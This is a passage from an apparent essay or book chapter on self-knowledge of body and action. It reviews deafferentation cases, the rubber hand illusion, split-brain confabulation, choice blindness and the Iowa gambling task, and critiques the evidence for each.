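In one task, participants' hands lay hidden under a mirror while they placed a cursor where they thought each knuckle and fingertip was. IW and KS told the experimenter where to move it. Healthy people's placements made their fingers only about 37% of their true length, compared with 49% for KS and 67% for IW. Both of them made the hand too wide, by 19% and 13%, whereas healthy people made it about 10% too narrow. IW's picture of his hands was the most accurate of all, and Miall and colleagues suggest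 that signals from the skin and joints distort other people's. However, he overestimated how far he could reach for coins by up to 7.8% of an arm's length, compared with 1.5% for his healthy group.

Another task tested whether participants responded faster to things near a hand they could see, as healthy people tend to do without intending it. Participants said "target" as soon as a black square appeared, sometimes close to one hand and sometimes beyond reach. KS showed the usual pattern and was faster overall than her healthy control group, averaging 360 milliseconds to their 479. IW averaged 546 milliseconds, and his times did not vary significantly with the square's position.

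Miall and colleagues conclude that KS has a crude but fast and automatic representation of her body, based on sight, while IW has a precise one that depends on slow, deliberate thought. IW could therefore describe his hands better than KS could describe hers, but showed less sign of using information about them automatically. KS's results support de Vignemont's claim that sight can contribute to a body schema, although perhaps only in someone who has relied on sight from birth.

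This evidence is weak, though. The response-time task measures attention rather than movement, and IW may have had an effect too small to detect in four sessions. Automatic processing has also not given KS better control of her hands than IW has of his. On a questionnaire about everyday hand use, where healthy adults would score 36, IW scored 34 and KS scored 10. KS has abnormal muscles and joints in her hands, rarely uses three fingers on each hand, and at first did not know those fingers' names, although she had been to law school. Her less accurate picture of her hands may come from how little she uses them.

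### Pointing to a touch that one cannot feel

IW shows that someone can lose the normal means of guiding movement and still know his body well. A double dissociation also requires people whose movements use information about the body that they cannot report. Paillard and his colleagues described such a patient in 1983. Rossetti, Holmes and colleagues call her AT in *Cognitive and bodily selves*, though her initials vary between publications. Brain damage had left her unable to feel a touch on her hand, but when asked to point to the spot, she did so more accurately than chance. Researchers call this ability *numbsense*.

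Rossetti, Rode and Boisson (1995), in *Implicit processing of somaesthetic information*, tested it more fully in a man known as JA. Damage to his thalamus, a relay for sensory signals deep in the brain, had removed all feeling on his right side. The experimenters blindfolded him, touched a spot on his right hand or arm and told him to point to it with his left hand. His accuracy was well above chance. He could also point to his own right fingertip after they had moved the arm, although he could not say where the arm was. But he failed when he had to show the touched spot on a life-size drawing of an arm.

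JA's pointing also fell to chance if he had to name the place while he pointed. Rossetti and colleagues think that trying to name it called up a conscious representation of the touch, which was empty, and that this overrode the information guiding his hand. But he was also at chance if he waited two seconds after a touch, or four seconds after a change in the arm's position. Naming may therefore have disrupted his pointing by delaying it, so that the information faded while he searched for a word. Either way, the information was fragile, and JA could not use it spontaneously because he did not know that anything had touched him. It could guide his actions only when the experimenters told him what would happen, how to respond and when.

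Paillard contrasted numbsense with the case of GL, a woman who had lost touch and proprioception to a nerve disease at 31. Like IW, she could still feel temperature, so Paillard touched her with something cold. She could name the place or show it on a picture very accurately. When she tried to point to it on her own body without looking, her pointing was random. Dijkerman adds that the experimenters had moved her hand to a new position first.

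GL therefore seems to complete the double dissociation, because she could report where the cold spot was but not reach it, while JA could reach the touched spot but not report it. Rossetti and colleagues doubt that the comparison is fair. To point to her hand without looking, GL had to know where both hands were and steer one to the other, and she had lost the sense that normally makes this possible. She may have had trouble controlling the pointing hand, rather than a problem with how her brain represented the cold spot. Letting her look tests this, and De Vignemont cites research in which GL pointed equally well to her own hand and to a picture once she could see. JA's stroke was also recent, whereas GL had had over ten years to adapt to her condition.

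Other researchers have questioned JA's side of the comparison. When a patient says "no, I felt nothing", the answer depends partly on how sure the patient wants to be before saying yes. Pointing involves no such threshold, so a weak sensation might be enough to guide it. In 2006, Harris, Karlov and Clifford tested healthy people with detection and pointing tasks that both forced a choice, and found that the participants could not locate touches they had failed to detect. This is a serious problem for any case that rests on yes-or-no answers, but less so for JA, who could not detect touches even when forced to choose. The objection also does not apply to his failure with the drawing, because he had to locate touches on both the drawing and his own arm, and succeeded only on his arm.

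Anema and her colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in *A double dissociation between somatosensory processing for perception and action* (2009) by testing two stroke patients who could both feel touch. De Vignemont reports that one patient, JO, pointed accurately to the touched spot on her own hand but not to the same spot on a map of the hand. The other, KE, did the opposite. JO also pointed accurately to ordinary visual targets and could return her arm to an earlier position, so neither poor sight nor a general movement problem explained her errors on the map.

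| Patient | Loss | Pointing to the spot on their own hand or arm | Showing the spot on a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JA | All feeling on the right side | Well above chance, without sight | Failed |
| GL | Touch and proprioception | At chance without sight, good with sight | Very accurate |
| JO | Some sensitivity to touch | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| KE | Some sensitivity to touch, some proprioception | Inaccurate | Accurate |

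KE did about as well as JO on tests of proprioception, so his damaged proprioception does not seem to explain why he missed his own hand. De Vignemont considers these two patients the most convincing evidence for the distinction, but regrets how little is known about their injuries. Chater's objection still applies to them. In both tasks, the brain must register which patch of skin the experimenter touched. To point to their own hand, patients must then work out where that patch is in space, and to use the map, they must match it to a picture. Damage to either of these later steps would produce the pattern in the table, even if the brain stored the location of the touch only once.

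### The rubber hand

Healthy people can also misjudge where a hand is without losing the ability to reach it. In the *rubber hand illusion*, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998, a participant's hand is hidden behind a screen while a rubber hand lies in view. The experimenter strokes both with paintbrushes at the same time. Most participants soon feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some feel that it belongs to them. When asked where their own hand is, they judge it to be closer to the rubber hand than it is. This shift does not occur when the experimenter strokes the two hands out of time, so researchers use that condition as a control.

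Kammers, de Vignemont and two colleagues used the rubber hand illusion in 2009 to compare judgements with movements. After the stroking, participants could see neither the rubber hand nor their own hands. They said where they felt the stroked hand was. They also quickly reached for the stroked hand with the other hand, reached for the other hand with the stroked one, and grasped a stick with both. Their judgements shifted towards the rubber hand, but their movements did not. Even after moving accurately, participants who judged the position again made the same kind of error.

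Botvinick and Cohen, however, had found that pointing did shift towards the rubber hand. De Vignemont's explanation is that their participants moved slowly and could adjust as they went, so pointing was a way of telling the experimenter where the hand felt to be. A fast reach leaves no time for this. Her explanation is plausible, and it raises a problem for all research on reports and actions, because the same arm movement can be either one, depending on how the person makes it. It also casts doubt on tests that ask brain-damaged patients to point to parts of their bodies, which some researchers have used to measure the body schema and others the body image.

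A later experiment from the same group weakened the case for a clean split. The experimenters shaped the rubber hand and the participant's hand as if to grasp something, sometimes with the rubber finger and thumb wider apart or closer together than the participant's own. They stroked the fingers and thumbs of both hands, then asked the participant to grasp an object. When the strokes had been synchronous, the gap between the rubber finger and thumb affected how wide participants opened their own. Dijkerman cites several other experiments in which bodily illusions altered movement. He concludes that perception and action interact extensively, and that researchers still have to work out when they do.

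Since reaching and grasping are partly separate processes, the two experiments do not contradict each other. The brain may keep an accurate record of the hand's position for reaching while the illusion changes its record of the hand's shape. But if an unaffected movement counts as evidence of a separate body schema, and an affected one only as evidence that schema and image interact, no result could count against the theory. The theory needs to predict beforehand which movements an illusion will change.

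### Body size in anorexia

Many people with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people starve themselves, overestimate the size of their bodies. Researchers long treated this as a disorder of the body image alone. In the early 2000s, Haggard and Wolpert left it out of their review because they saw little evidence that it was specially connected with the control of movement.

Later experiments suggest that anorexia distorts the body schema as well as the body image. People with anorexia turn their shoulders to walk through openings that are wider, relative to their bodies, than those at which healthy people start to turn. They therefore move as if they were larger than they are, which matches how they describe their size. Similarly, Garbarini's patients believed that a paralysed hand was drawing and also planned its movements.

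This agreement could arise in several ways. A woman who believes she is too wide for a doorway may turn deliberately, much as IW moves by thinking about his body, though this is less likely when walkers are given something else to think about. She may also turn early because she particularly dislikes brushing against things, whatever size she thinks she is. Or her brain may still guide her movements by the size she was before she lost weight, in which case her body schema would be out of date and might partly cause the false belief.

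People with anorexia also experience a stronger rubber hand illusion than healthy people. Dijkerman reports that researchers usually link a stronger illusion to a weaker sense of owning one's body. This is consistent with a disturbance that goes beyond a mistaken opinion about weight. But the illusion concerns where a hand is and whose it is, so it does not explain why patients overestimate their size.

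### How many representations?

De Vignemont mainly objects that the body image has no definition of its own. It tends to include whatever is left once researchers have described the body schema, from how a leg looks to the knowledge that wrists and ankles are joints. As a result, competent researchers can classify the same disorder in opposite ways, which suggests that the distinction doesn't explain much. People with *personal neglect* ignore one side of their own bodies and may comb only half their hair. Gallagher counts this as damage to the body image with the schema intact, while the neurologist Branch Coslett argues for the reverse. De Vignemont suspects that it is mainly a problem of attention.

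Two representations may also be too few. Some researchers divide the body image into a map of how the parts of the body fit together and a store of knowledge about their names and functions. They point to patients with *autotopagnosia*, who cannot locate parts of their own bodies on request but can usually use them, and to others who have lost only the words for body parts. The same reasoning could justify adding representations almost indefinitely. De Vignemont lists more than thirty disorders of bodily awareness, and positing a separate representation for each pattern of damage would redescribe the patients' symptoms without explaining them.

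She replies by keeping the body schema and defining it more carefully. In her account, a representation belongs to the schema if it carries information about the body that the brain uses to guide movement. This includes lasting facts, such as the length of an arm, as well as the arm's current position. The schema can also be conscious. People who deliberately imagine making a movement are aware of their bodies in action, and she takes them to be aware of the schema itself. So, contrary to Gallagher, whether people can report a representation does not determine whether it belongs to the body schema or the body image.

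To explain why the two sometimes agree and sometimes don't, de Vignemont turns to a mathematical account of how the brain combines its senses. The brain weighs each signal by its reliability and takes account of what it already expects, and the weights can change with the task. In a simplified version,

estimated position = w × seen position + (1 − w) × felt position,

where w is the weight given to sight. Suppose that a rubber hand lies 15 cm from the real one. If w is 0.2 when a person judges where the hand is, the judgement will be wrong by 3 cm. If w is 0 when the brain plans a reach, the reach will be accurate. (These numbers are invented.) A mistake may also matter more in a movement than in an answer, which would give the brain a reason to use different weights.

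De Vignemont takes this to produce two types of representation, one for action and one for other purposes. But the formula fits equally well if the brain keeps one set of signals and combines them afresh for each task. That account can also explain why people still misjudged the hand's position after reaching for it accurately, since the judgement would go on using its own weights. The rubber hand experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a difference in how the brain uses information about the body than for two separate stores of it.

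In *What is the body schema?*, de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021) tighten the definition again. They observe that many kinds of knowledge can guide a movement. Someone cutting a cake into six equal slices can work out that each needs an angle of 60 degrees and move the knife accordingly, but nobody would call arithmetic part of the body schema. They propose that the schema represents the body in a form that the brain's movement system can use directly, and that it constrains movement, so people normally cannot help using it. Someone whose arm feels stretched because of a vibrating device on the biceps will still point to where the hand really is.

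They then divide the schema by purpose. One part is for reaching and handling things, concentrates on the hands, and readily extends to tools. After using a long mechanical grabber, people reach with their bare hand as if their arm had grown. Another part is for protecting the body, covers all of it, and normally excludes tools, which is why people can stir boiling soup with a spoon without flinching. This division answers the criticism of vagueness better than the criticism that researchers keep adding representations.

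On the 2021 definition, much of what IW does resembles cutting the cake. He looks at his arm, thinks about where it should go and turns that thought into a movement. He can report the information that guides his action, but using it takes these extra steps, which most people never need. The body schema is therefore only one kind of self-information that guides action, and a person can act on what they know about their body without a representation that makes acting on it automatic.

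## Split-brain patients who explain actions they did not choose

People can be wrong about why they just did something, as well as about the state of their bodies. The best-known examples come from patients who had their brain hemispheres surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy. One of them picked out a card because of a picture he could not describe, then fluently gave a reason that had nothing to do with the picture. Like the stroke patients who claimed to have moved a paralysed arm, he seems to have been confabulating, but he had really made the movement he was explaining.

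### The operation and the tests

In a *split-brain* operation, surgeons cut the *corpus callosum*, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that links matching areas of the two hemispheres. The operation, now rare, is meant to stop severe seizures from spreading across the brain when other treatments have failed. Some surgeons also cut smaller links nearby, but all leave the connections deep in the brain intact. Patients recover so well that, as *A little history goes a long way* recounts, the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum was for. He first studied cats and monkeys, then in the 1960s worked with Michael Gazzaniga and others on tests that revealed how the operation affects people.

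The tests rely on how the brain receives images. Each eye sends whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right to the left hemisphere, so covering one eye would not keep a picture from either hemisphere. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes the usual method. The patient sits about a metre from a screen and looks at a central dot while a word or picture appears on one side for 100 to 150 milliseconds. That is too short for him to move his eyes towards it, which would bring it to both hemispheres.

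In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand, though both can move either upper arm. A split-brain patient can therefore name a picture that appears on the right. When a picture appears on the left, he typically says he saw nothing, but his left hand can pick out a matching object.

### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this method to study how patients explain what their left hand does. Their most famous subject was a boy known as P.S. (not the stroke patient with the same initials in the tea-tray experiment). A picture of a chicken's claw appeared on the right of the screen, so it reached his left hemisphere. A snow scene appeared on the left and reached his right hemisphere. He then had to point to the cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left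 hand chose a shovel, both correct matches.

The experimenter asked him why he had picked the chicken and the shovel. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes his reply, "The chicken claw goes with the chicken," to which he added that a shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed. He was right about the chicken, but the shovel matched the snow scene, which his left hemisphere had not received. He therefore explained the shovel by the claw, which that hemisphere had received. According to *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, he offered this explanation as a fact, not a guess.

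Other trials used commands. In one described in Macmillan's textbook chapter *5.2 Our Divided Brain*, the word "Walk" reaches only the patient's right hemisphere, and he gets up and walks. Asked why, he answers, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke," rather than saying that he has no idea.

Gazzaniga calls the source of these answers the *interpreter*. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), he describes it as a mechanism in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for the reasons behind events, including a person's own behaviour. He suggests that its explanations help people to feel unified although their brains consist of many specialised parts. The trials show only that some patients gave false reasons for what they did. Gazzaniga hypothesises that a special mechanism produced those reasons and that it also operates in the left hemispheres of healthy people.

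Gazzaniga supports it with a guessing game that requires no speech. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and guess "top" on about 80% of trials, so they are right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere settled on "top" and the left kept searching for a pattern. The hemispheres do differ here, but looking for a pattern in lights differs from explaining one's own actions. The card trial does not show that only the left hemisphere makes up reasons either, because a right hemisphere without speech cannot answer "why?".

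### How much the famous trials show

The Scientific American article does not report how often patients explained a choice or how often they said they did not know, so it is unclear whether P.S. invented reasons habitually or only occasionally. Split-brain patients do not fill every gap in their knowledge with a story, since they readily say that they saw nothing on the left. They seem to invent reasons when someone asks why they did something they have just watched themselves do.

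The command trials also depend on unusual patients, because the right hemisphere has to read the command. Gazzaniga writes that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even basic language, and that his first three patients were exceptions. LeDoux and colleagues considered P.S. even more unusual. His seizures had begun in the left hemisphere when he was about two, which may have led his right hemisphere to take on more language than usual. They warned that his case shows only what is possible.

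His unusual abilities did let researchers ask each hemisphere questions about himself. For example, they asked aloud, "Who blank?" and flashed the missing words "are you?" on the left. He could not say what the missing words were, but he spelled "Paul", his own name, with Scrabble letters, mostly using his left hand. When they asked in this way which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but shortly afterwards he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. So he may have had two sets of self-knowledge that he could report and that partly disagreed. But one spelled answer and one spoken answer are weak evidence, since many teenagers would name different jobs on different occasions, and his right hand sometimes helped with the spelling. In one test the two hemispheres rated many words differently, but about a month later they gave the same rating to 12 of 16 personal words, including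 the names of people he knew.

P.S. also had little reason to doubt his story about the chicken shed. He had seen a claw, and he could see his own hand pointing to a shovel. All his life, he had used his hands to choose things for reasons he could state, and being asked "why?" implied that he had a reason this time too. A bystander who knew only about the claw and the two cards might well have given the same answer. It would be a sensible inference from incomplete evidence, and explaining it would not require a special mechanism for making things up. To show that something more was going on, researchers would need to offer patients "I don't know" as an acceptable answer and compare their confidence in false reasons with their confidence in true ones.

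A single trial cannot show that the reason was false. With four cards to choose from, the left hand would pick the shovel a quarter of the time by chance if it had no guidance from the snow picture. Or the left hemisphere might have moved the left arm towards the shovel because shovels go with chicken sheds. Only a run of trials in which the left hand keeps matching pictures shown on the left rules out both possibilities. Gazzaniga reports that both hands made the right choices easily, but gives no figures.

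### Information that crosses without the corpus callosum

The inference also assumes that the snow scene could not influence what P.S. said. Split-brain patients can get information across, for example by *cross-cueing*, in which an action controlled by one hemisphere serves as a signal to the other. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. The larger the number, the longer he took, and he admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". He had found a way to work out the number even though his speech did not have direct access to it.

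Other apparent transfers between the hemispheres happen outside the brain. When one hemisphere received the word "bow" and the other "arrow", a patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the patient J.W. drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog in a bun. The hemispheres had taken turns controlling the same hand, so the two ideas were combined only on paper.

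Connections deep in the brain may carry some information too. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers from both sides of the debate, reports that every patient tested could indicate, with either hand or in words, that something had appeared anywhere in view, and where. Patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not tell what it was. If P.S. knew there had been a second picture he could not identify, he had more reason to doubt his story than the usual account allows. But he could not have learned about the snow from a vague impression of something on the left, and his answer gives no sign that he knew about it.

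Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) posed a more radical challenge in *Split brain*. They tested two patients whose brain scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As in the classic findings, neither could reliably compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both patients recognised the location, orientation and identity of things on either side well above chance, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. This held even when they were highly confident of their answers, and Pinto and colleagues took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

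De Haan and colleagues describe a patient whose results are especially hard to fit into the textbook account. He was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures with words when they appeared on the right, regardless of how he answered. On the textbook account, he should have done better with his left hand for pictures on the left and with speech for pictures on the right.

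Volz and colleagues replied that cross-cueing, deep connections and control of an arm by the hemisphere on the same side could each have produced the results. Pinto's group had argued that cross-cueing should take time, whereas their patient pointed equally fast in both conditions. Volz and colleagues thought years of practice might have made the signals very quick. They also noted that Pinto's group had not published response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would matter most. In a 1971 experiment, patients took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one of two numbers when it appeared on the left.

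The operation has become rare, but researchers have recently tested new patients. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared BT, a man who still had about one centimetre of his corpus callosum at the back, with three people whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient was asked to show the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, the patient was asked to name an object by feeling it with the left hand.

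| Patient | Corpus callosum | Showing the place on the same hand | Showing it on the other hand | Naming objects in the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Cut completely | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Cut completely | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Cut completely | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Bekir and colleagues see this as a replication of the classic findings and as evidence against Pinto. TJ's results are striking, because guessing alone should have given her seven or eight right answers out of 30 when tested on the other hand. The other results in the table are weaker evidence. BT counts as able to name objects and NR as unable, though their scores differ by one object, and NR is unlikely to have guessed three names correctly unless he knew which objects to expect. The tests also differ from Pinto's, which used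 vision and many more kinds of judgement.

BT's results surprised the researchers, who had expected him to fail the tests of touch because the part he had kept normally links visual areas. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports brain-imaging evidence consistent with his performance. Earlier patients with a similar remnant had shown some deficits within months of surgery, while BT had had about six years to adapt. Given enough time, a very narrow connection may therefore be enough to make the information that guides one hand available to speech and to the other hand. Deeper brain connections were apparently not enough on their own, because the other three patients had those too.

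TJ also gave a new example of a dubious explanation. When she could not arrange coloured cubes into a simple square with her right hand, she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter produced her explanation. But her left hemisphere controlled the hand that failed, so she was explaining her own failure rather than an action that had begun in the other hemisphere. A stroke patient may similarly blame a sprain for an arm that does not move.

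According to the joint review, there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether these patients have one consciousness or two. P.S.'s false explanation is possible either way, because even a person with one consciousness may act on information he cannot report in speech and then guess at the reason for his action.

### Reasons that healthy people give

If the guess is an ordinary inference, healthy people should make similar mistakes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people do. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked directly.

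Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read about a job applicant, judged her and said how much facts such as her good looks had influenced them. People who had not read the application guessed how such facts would affect a judgement. The two groups gave very similar answers, and both were mostly wrong about the actual effects, except on judgements of intelligence. The participants apparently knew little about their own reasons that an outsider could not have guessed. Researchers can make the same comparison for anything that explains its own behaviour, including a language model that misdescribes how it reached an answer.

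Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the participants had no fair chance of being right. The researchers measured each influence by comparing groups, and a participant who saw only one version of the application could not know how she would have judged the other. This objection makes the participants' errors less surprising, but it also means accepting that people cannot find out what has influenced them just by looking inward.

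Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different problem with the stockings study in 2014. A shopper might work from left to right and keep the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before. She would then tend to choose the rightmost pair without ever considering its position. Her denial that position influenced her would be correct about what she had in mind, and she might have described her procedure if anyone had asked.

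### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues removed some of this uncertainty by changing the outcome of a choice. In an experiment published in 2005, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

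The participants noticed the switch at once on 13% of these trials. Including those who said later that they had suspected something, the total was no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Many participants justified the choice they had not made by citing features of the wrong face. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. The researchers found little difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and switched ones, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell them apart.

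Later experiments extended the effect to topics that people care about more. Before the 2010 Swedish election, researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a policy questionnaire and asked them to explain the altered answers. The voters corrected only 22% of them.

These rates may underestimate what people notice. A participant who senses something odd may keep quiet out of politeness or assume that she made a mistake. She may also have forgotten a face she saw for a few seconds, in which case we learn that she remembers her choice poorly, and less about whether she knows why she made it. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues tested how much better recall would help. An interviewer guided some participants through a detailed, moment-by-moment description of how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80% of the switches, compared with 33% among people without this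 help. Choice blindness is therefore not a fixed limit on self-knowledge. But the interview may have improved detection simply by strengthening participants' memory of the face, so the result does not prove that they described their reasons accurately.

A false belief about a choice can also affect later choices. In 2014 Johansson and his colleagues reported that participants who had accepted a switched face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. Their false belief about what they preferred seems to have guided their later choice. P.S.'s explanation might have had a similar effect if he had gone on to choose more cards, but the published trial ends there.

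### Do people always interpret themselves?

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers draws the much more general conclusion that people never have direct access to their own attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and decisions. He argues that they work out what they think and want with the same abilities they use to understand other people. He allows that they are directly aware of sensory experiences, including sights, feelings, mental images and inner speech. These experiences give them far more evidence about themselves than about anyone else, and they interpret it so quickly that it feels like simply knowing.

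Carruthers uses confabulation as evidence that people do not normally have direct access to their decisions. P.S. interpreted his own hand's movements much as he would have interpreted a stranger's, and he seems not to have noticed that he was doing so. If people normally had such access, Carruthers argues, they ought to notice when it was missing.

The main reply is that people may use both methods. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that people detect their own beliefs and desires through a separate mechanism and use interpretation to explain their behaviour. On this view, confabulation shows that people interpret themselves when direct access fails or was never available, not that they always do. Most of the evidence fits this reply because it concerns the causes of a choice. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred the stockings on the right, but nobody showed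 that they were wrong about which pair they preferred.

Carruthers therefore looks for errors about attitudes themselves. In a 1980 experiment by Gary Wells and Richard Petty, students nodded or shook their heads while listening to an editorial, supposedly to test headphones. Those who nodded agreed with the editorial more afterwards than those who shook their heads. Carruthers would say that they took their nodding as evidence of what they thought. But nodding may have changed what they thought, in which case they reported their new opinion correctly.

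Choice blindness comes closer to an error about an attitude, since people endorsed a preference opposite to the one they had just shown. But a participant may have formed a new preference while looking at the face in her hand. Showing that people know their own attitudes better than observers do would not settle the matter either, because Carruthers expects people to have better evidence about themselves. His opponents would need a case in which someone correctly reports an attitude that they could not have inferred from their behaviour or sensory experience, including inner speech.

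## Frontal-lobe damage: knowing the right choice and not making it

Some people with frontal-lobe damage can name the right choice and still don't make it, like the invented Patient A, who described a limit correctly and then ignored it. This is the reverse of P.S.'s problem, since he chose the shovel because of a picture that he could not name. Only one of the experiments tests how well people know their own conduct. Several others test what they know about a card game or an instruction, which is not self-knowledge.

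### EVR

A man known as EVR had a successful career and a happy marriage until he needed surgery for a tumour beneath his frontal lobes. Afterwards he divorced twice and entered business ventures that predictably bankrupted him. The damage was in his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. This region overlaps with the *orbitofrontal cortex*, just above the eye sockets, and researchers often use either name when describing the damage in similar patients.

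*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a man who often decided against his own interests and didn't learn from his mistakes. Yet his memory and general knowledge were intact, and he got perfect scores on a card-sorting test that requires people to notice when the sorting rule changes. In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient* (Saver and Damasio, 1991), the same man solved social problems and ethical dilemmas, presented in words, about as well as healthy people. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list several similar cases, and clinicians in the 1970s coined the term "pseudopsychopathy" for such changes in people whose test scores were nearly normal.

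Someone reading a written problem knows that there is a problem and has the relevant facts. In life, EVR had to notice the problem and the facts for himself, which may have been the harder part. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with such damage were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A husband who doesn't see that his wife is upset may know how to comfort her and never do it. To show that someone knew better when he chose badly, researchers needed to question him and watch him choose in the same situation.

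### The Iowa gambling task

Bechara's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, which the player doesn't know in advance.

| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties | Total penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
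|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare, very large | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, small | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | $250 | +$250 |

The expected value of a card is its win minus the average penalty. For deck B this is $100 − ($1,250 ÷ 10) = −$25, and for deck D it is $50 − ($250 ÷ 10) = +$25. At these rates, a player who drew 100 cards would lose $2,500 from the bad decks, more than the whole loan, or gain $2,500 from the good ones. Players have to rely on an impression of the decks, because even healthy people with excellent memories could not work out the figures as they played.

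In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people began by sampling every deck, often favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. EVR and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group. EVR did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and then six months later. The researchers had picked patients with a record of bad decisions, so the experiment does not show how often this kind of damage leads to bad decisions.

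In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players to tell them everything they knew about it. They measured slight changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the risky decks by card 50 and could explain the game by card 80. But they seemed to favour the good decks, and to sweat more before reaching for a bad one, while they still said they had no idea what was going on. Three in ten healthy players never explained the game but still chose well.

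The patients did not sweat more before choosing from the bad decks. Several of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, according to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005). Healthy players chose well before they knew why, so the experiment seemed to show a double dissociation between knowing the right choice and making it.

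The neurologist Antonio Damasio, a member of the group, uses the *somatic marker hypothesis* to explain how someone can know the right choice and not make it. He proposes that when people consider an option, they partly relive the bodily emotions that followed similar choices in the past. These feelings mark the option as good or bad, sometimes without the person noticing. If damage to the ventromedial cortex prevents this, EVR might foresee a bankruptcy and not be put off by it.

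### What the players really knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions had missed much of what healthy players knew. People may not mention a half-formed idea unless asked about it. The researchers put the original questions to 20 students and much more specific ones to another 20. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how big the losses were, so the researchers could calculate the average result implied by each player's estimates.

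Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. The $100 decks are ahead early in the game, and one of them pays out on nine cards in a row before its first loss, of $1,250, so choosing them at that stage is reasonable.

From the first interruption on, most players who were asked the specific questions could identify one of their best decks. Nearly everyone who chose well also gave estimates that would justify the choice. One apparent exception seemed to be playing at random. Another gave misleading figures three times, but her comments showed that she understood enough to choose well. The students who were asked the original questions had results much like those from 1997, so the questions probably caused the difference.

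This removes most of the reason to think that healthy players choose well before they know why. The earlier evidence was also weak, because their preference for the good decks before they had any hunch was not statistically significant. Maia and McClelland caution that although their players knew enough to explain their choices, this does not prove that the knowledge caused those choices.

Maia and McClelland tested only healthy people, so their result does not undercut the finding that some patients identified the bad decks and still chose them. It may even make that finding more striking, because if open-ended questions underestimate what players know, some of the patients who could not explain the game may also have known which decks to avoid.

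Healthy players, however, also named good decks more reliably than they chose them. Bechara and colleagues took this as further evidence that knowledge alone does not guarantee good decisions. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that anyone who is unsure about the decks should sometimes try the others to learn more. An occasional card from a bad deck therefore doesn't show that a player is failing to use what he knows. To show that failure, a patient has to keep preferring the bad decks well beyond what healthy players do.

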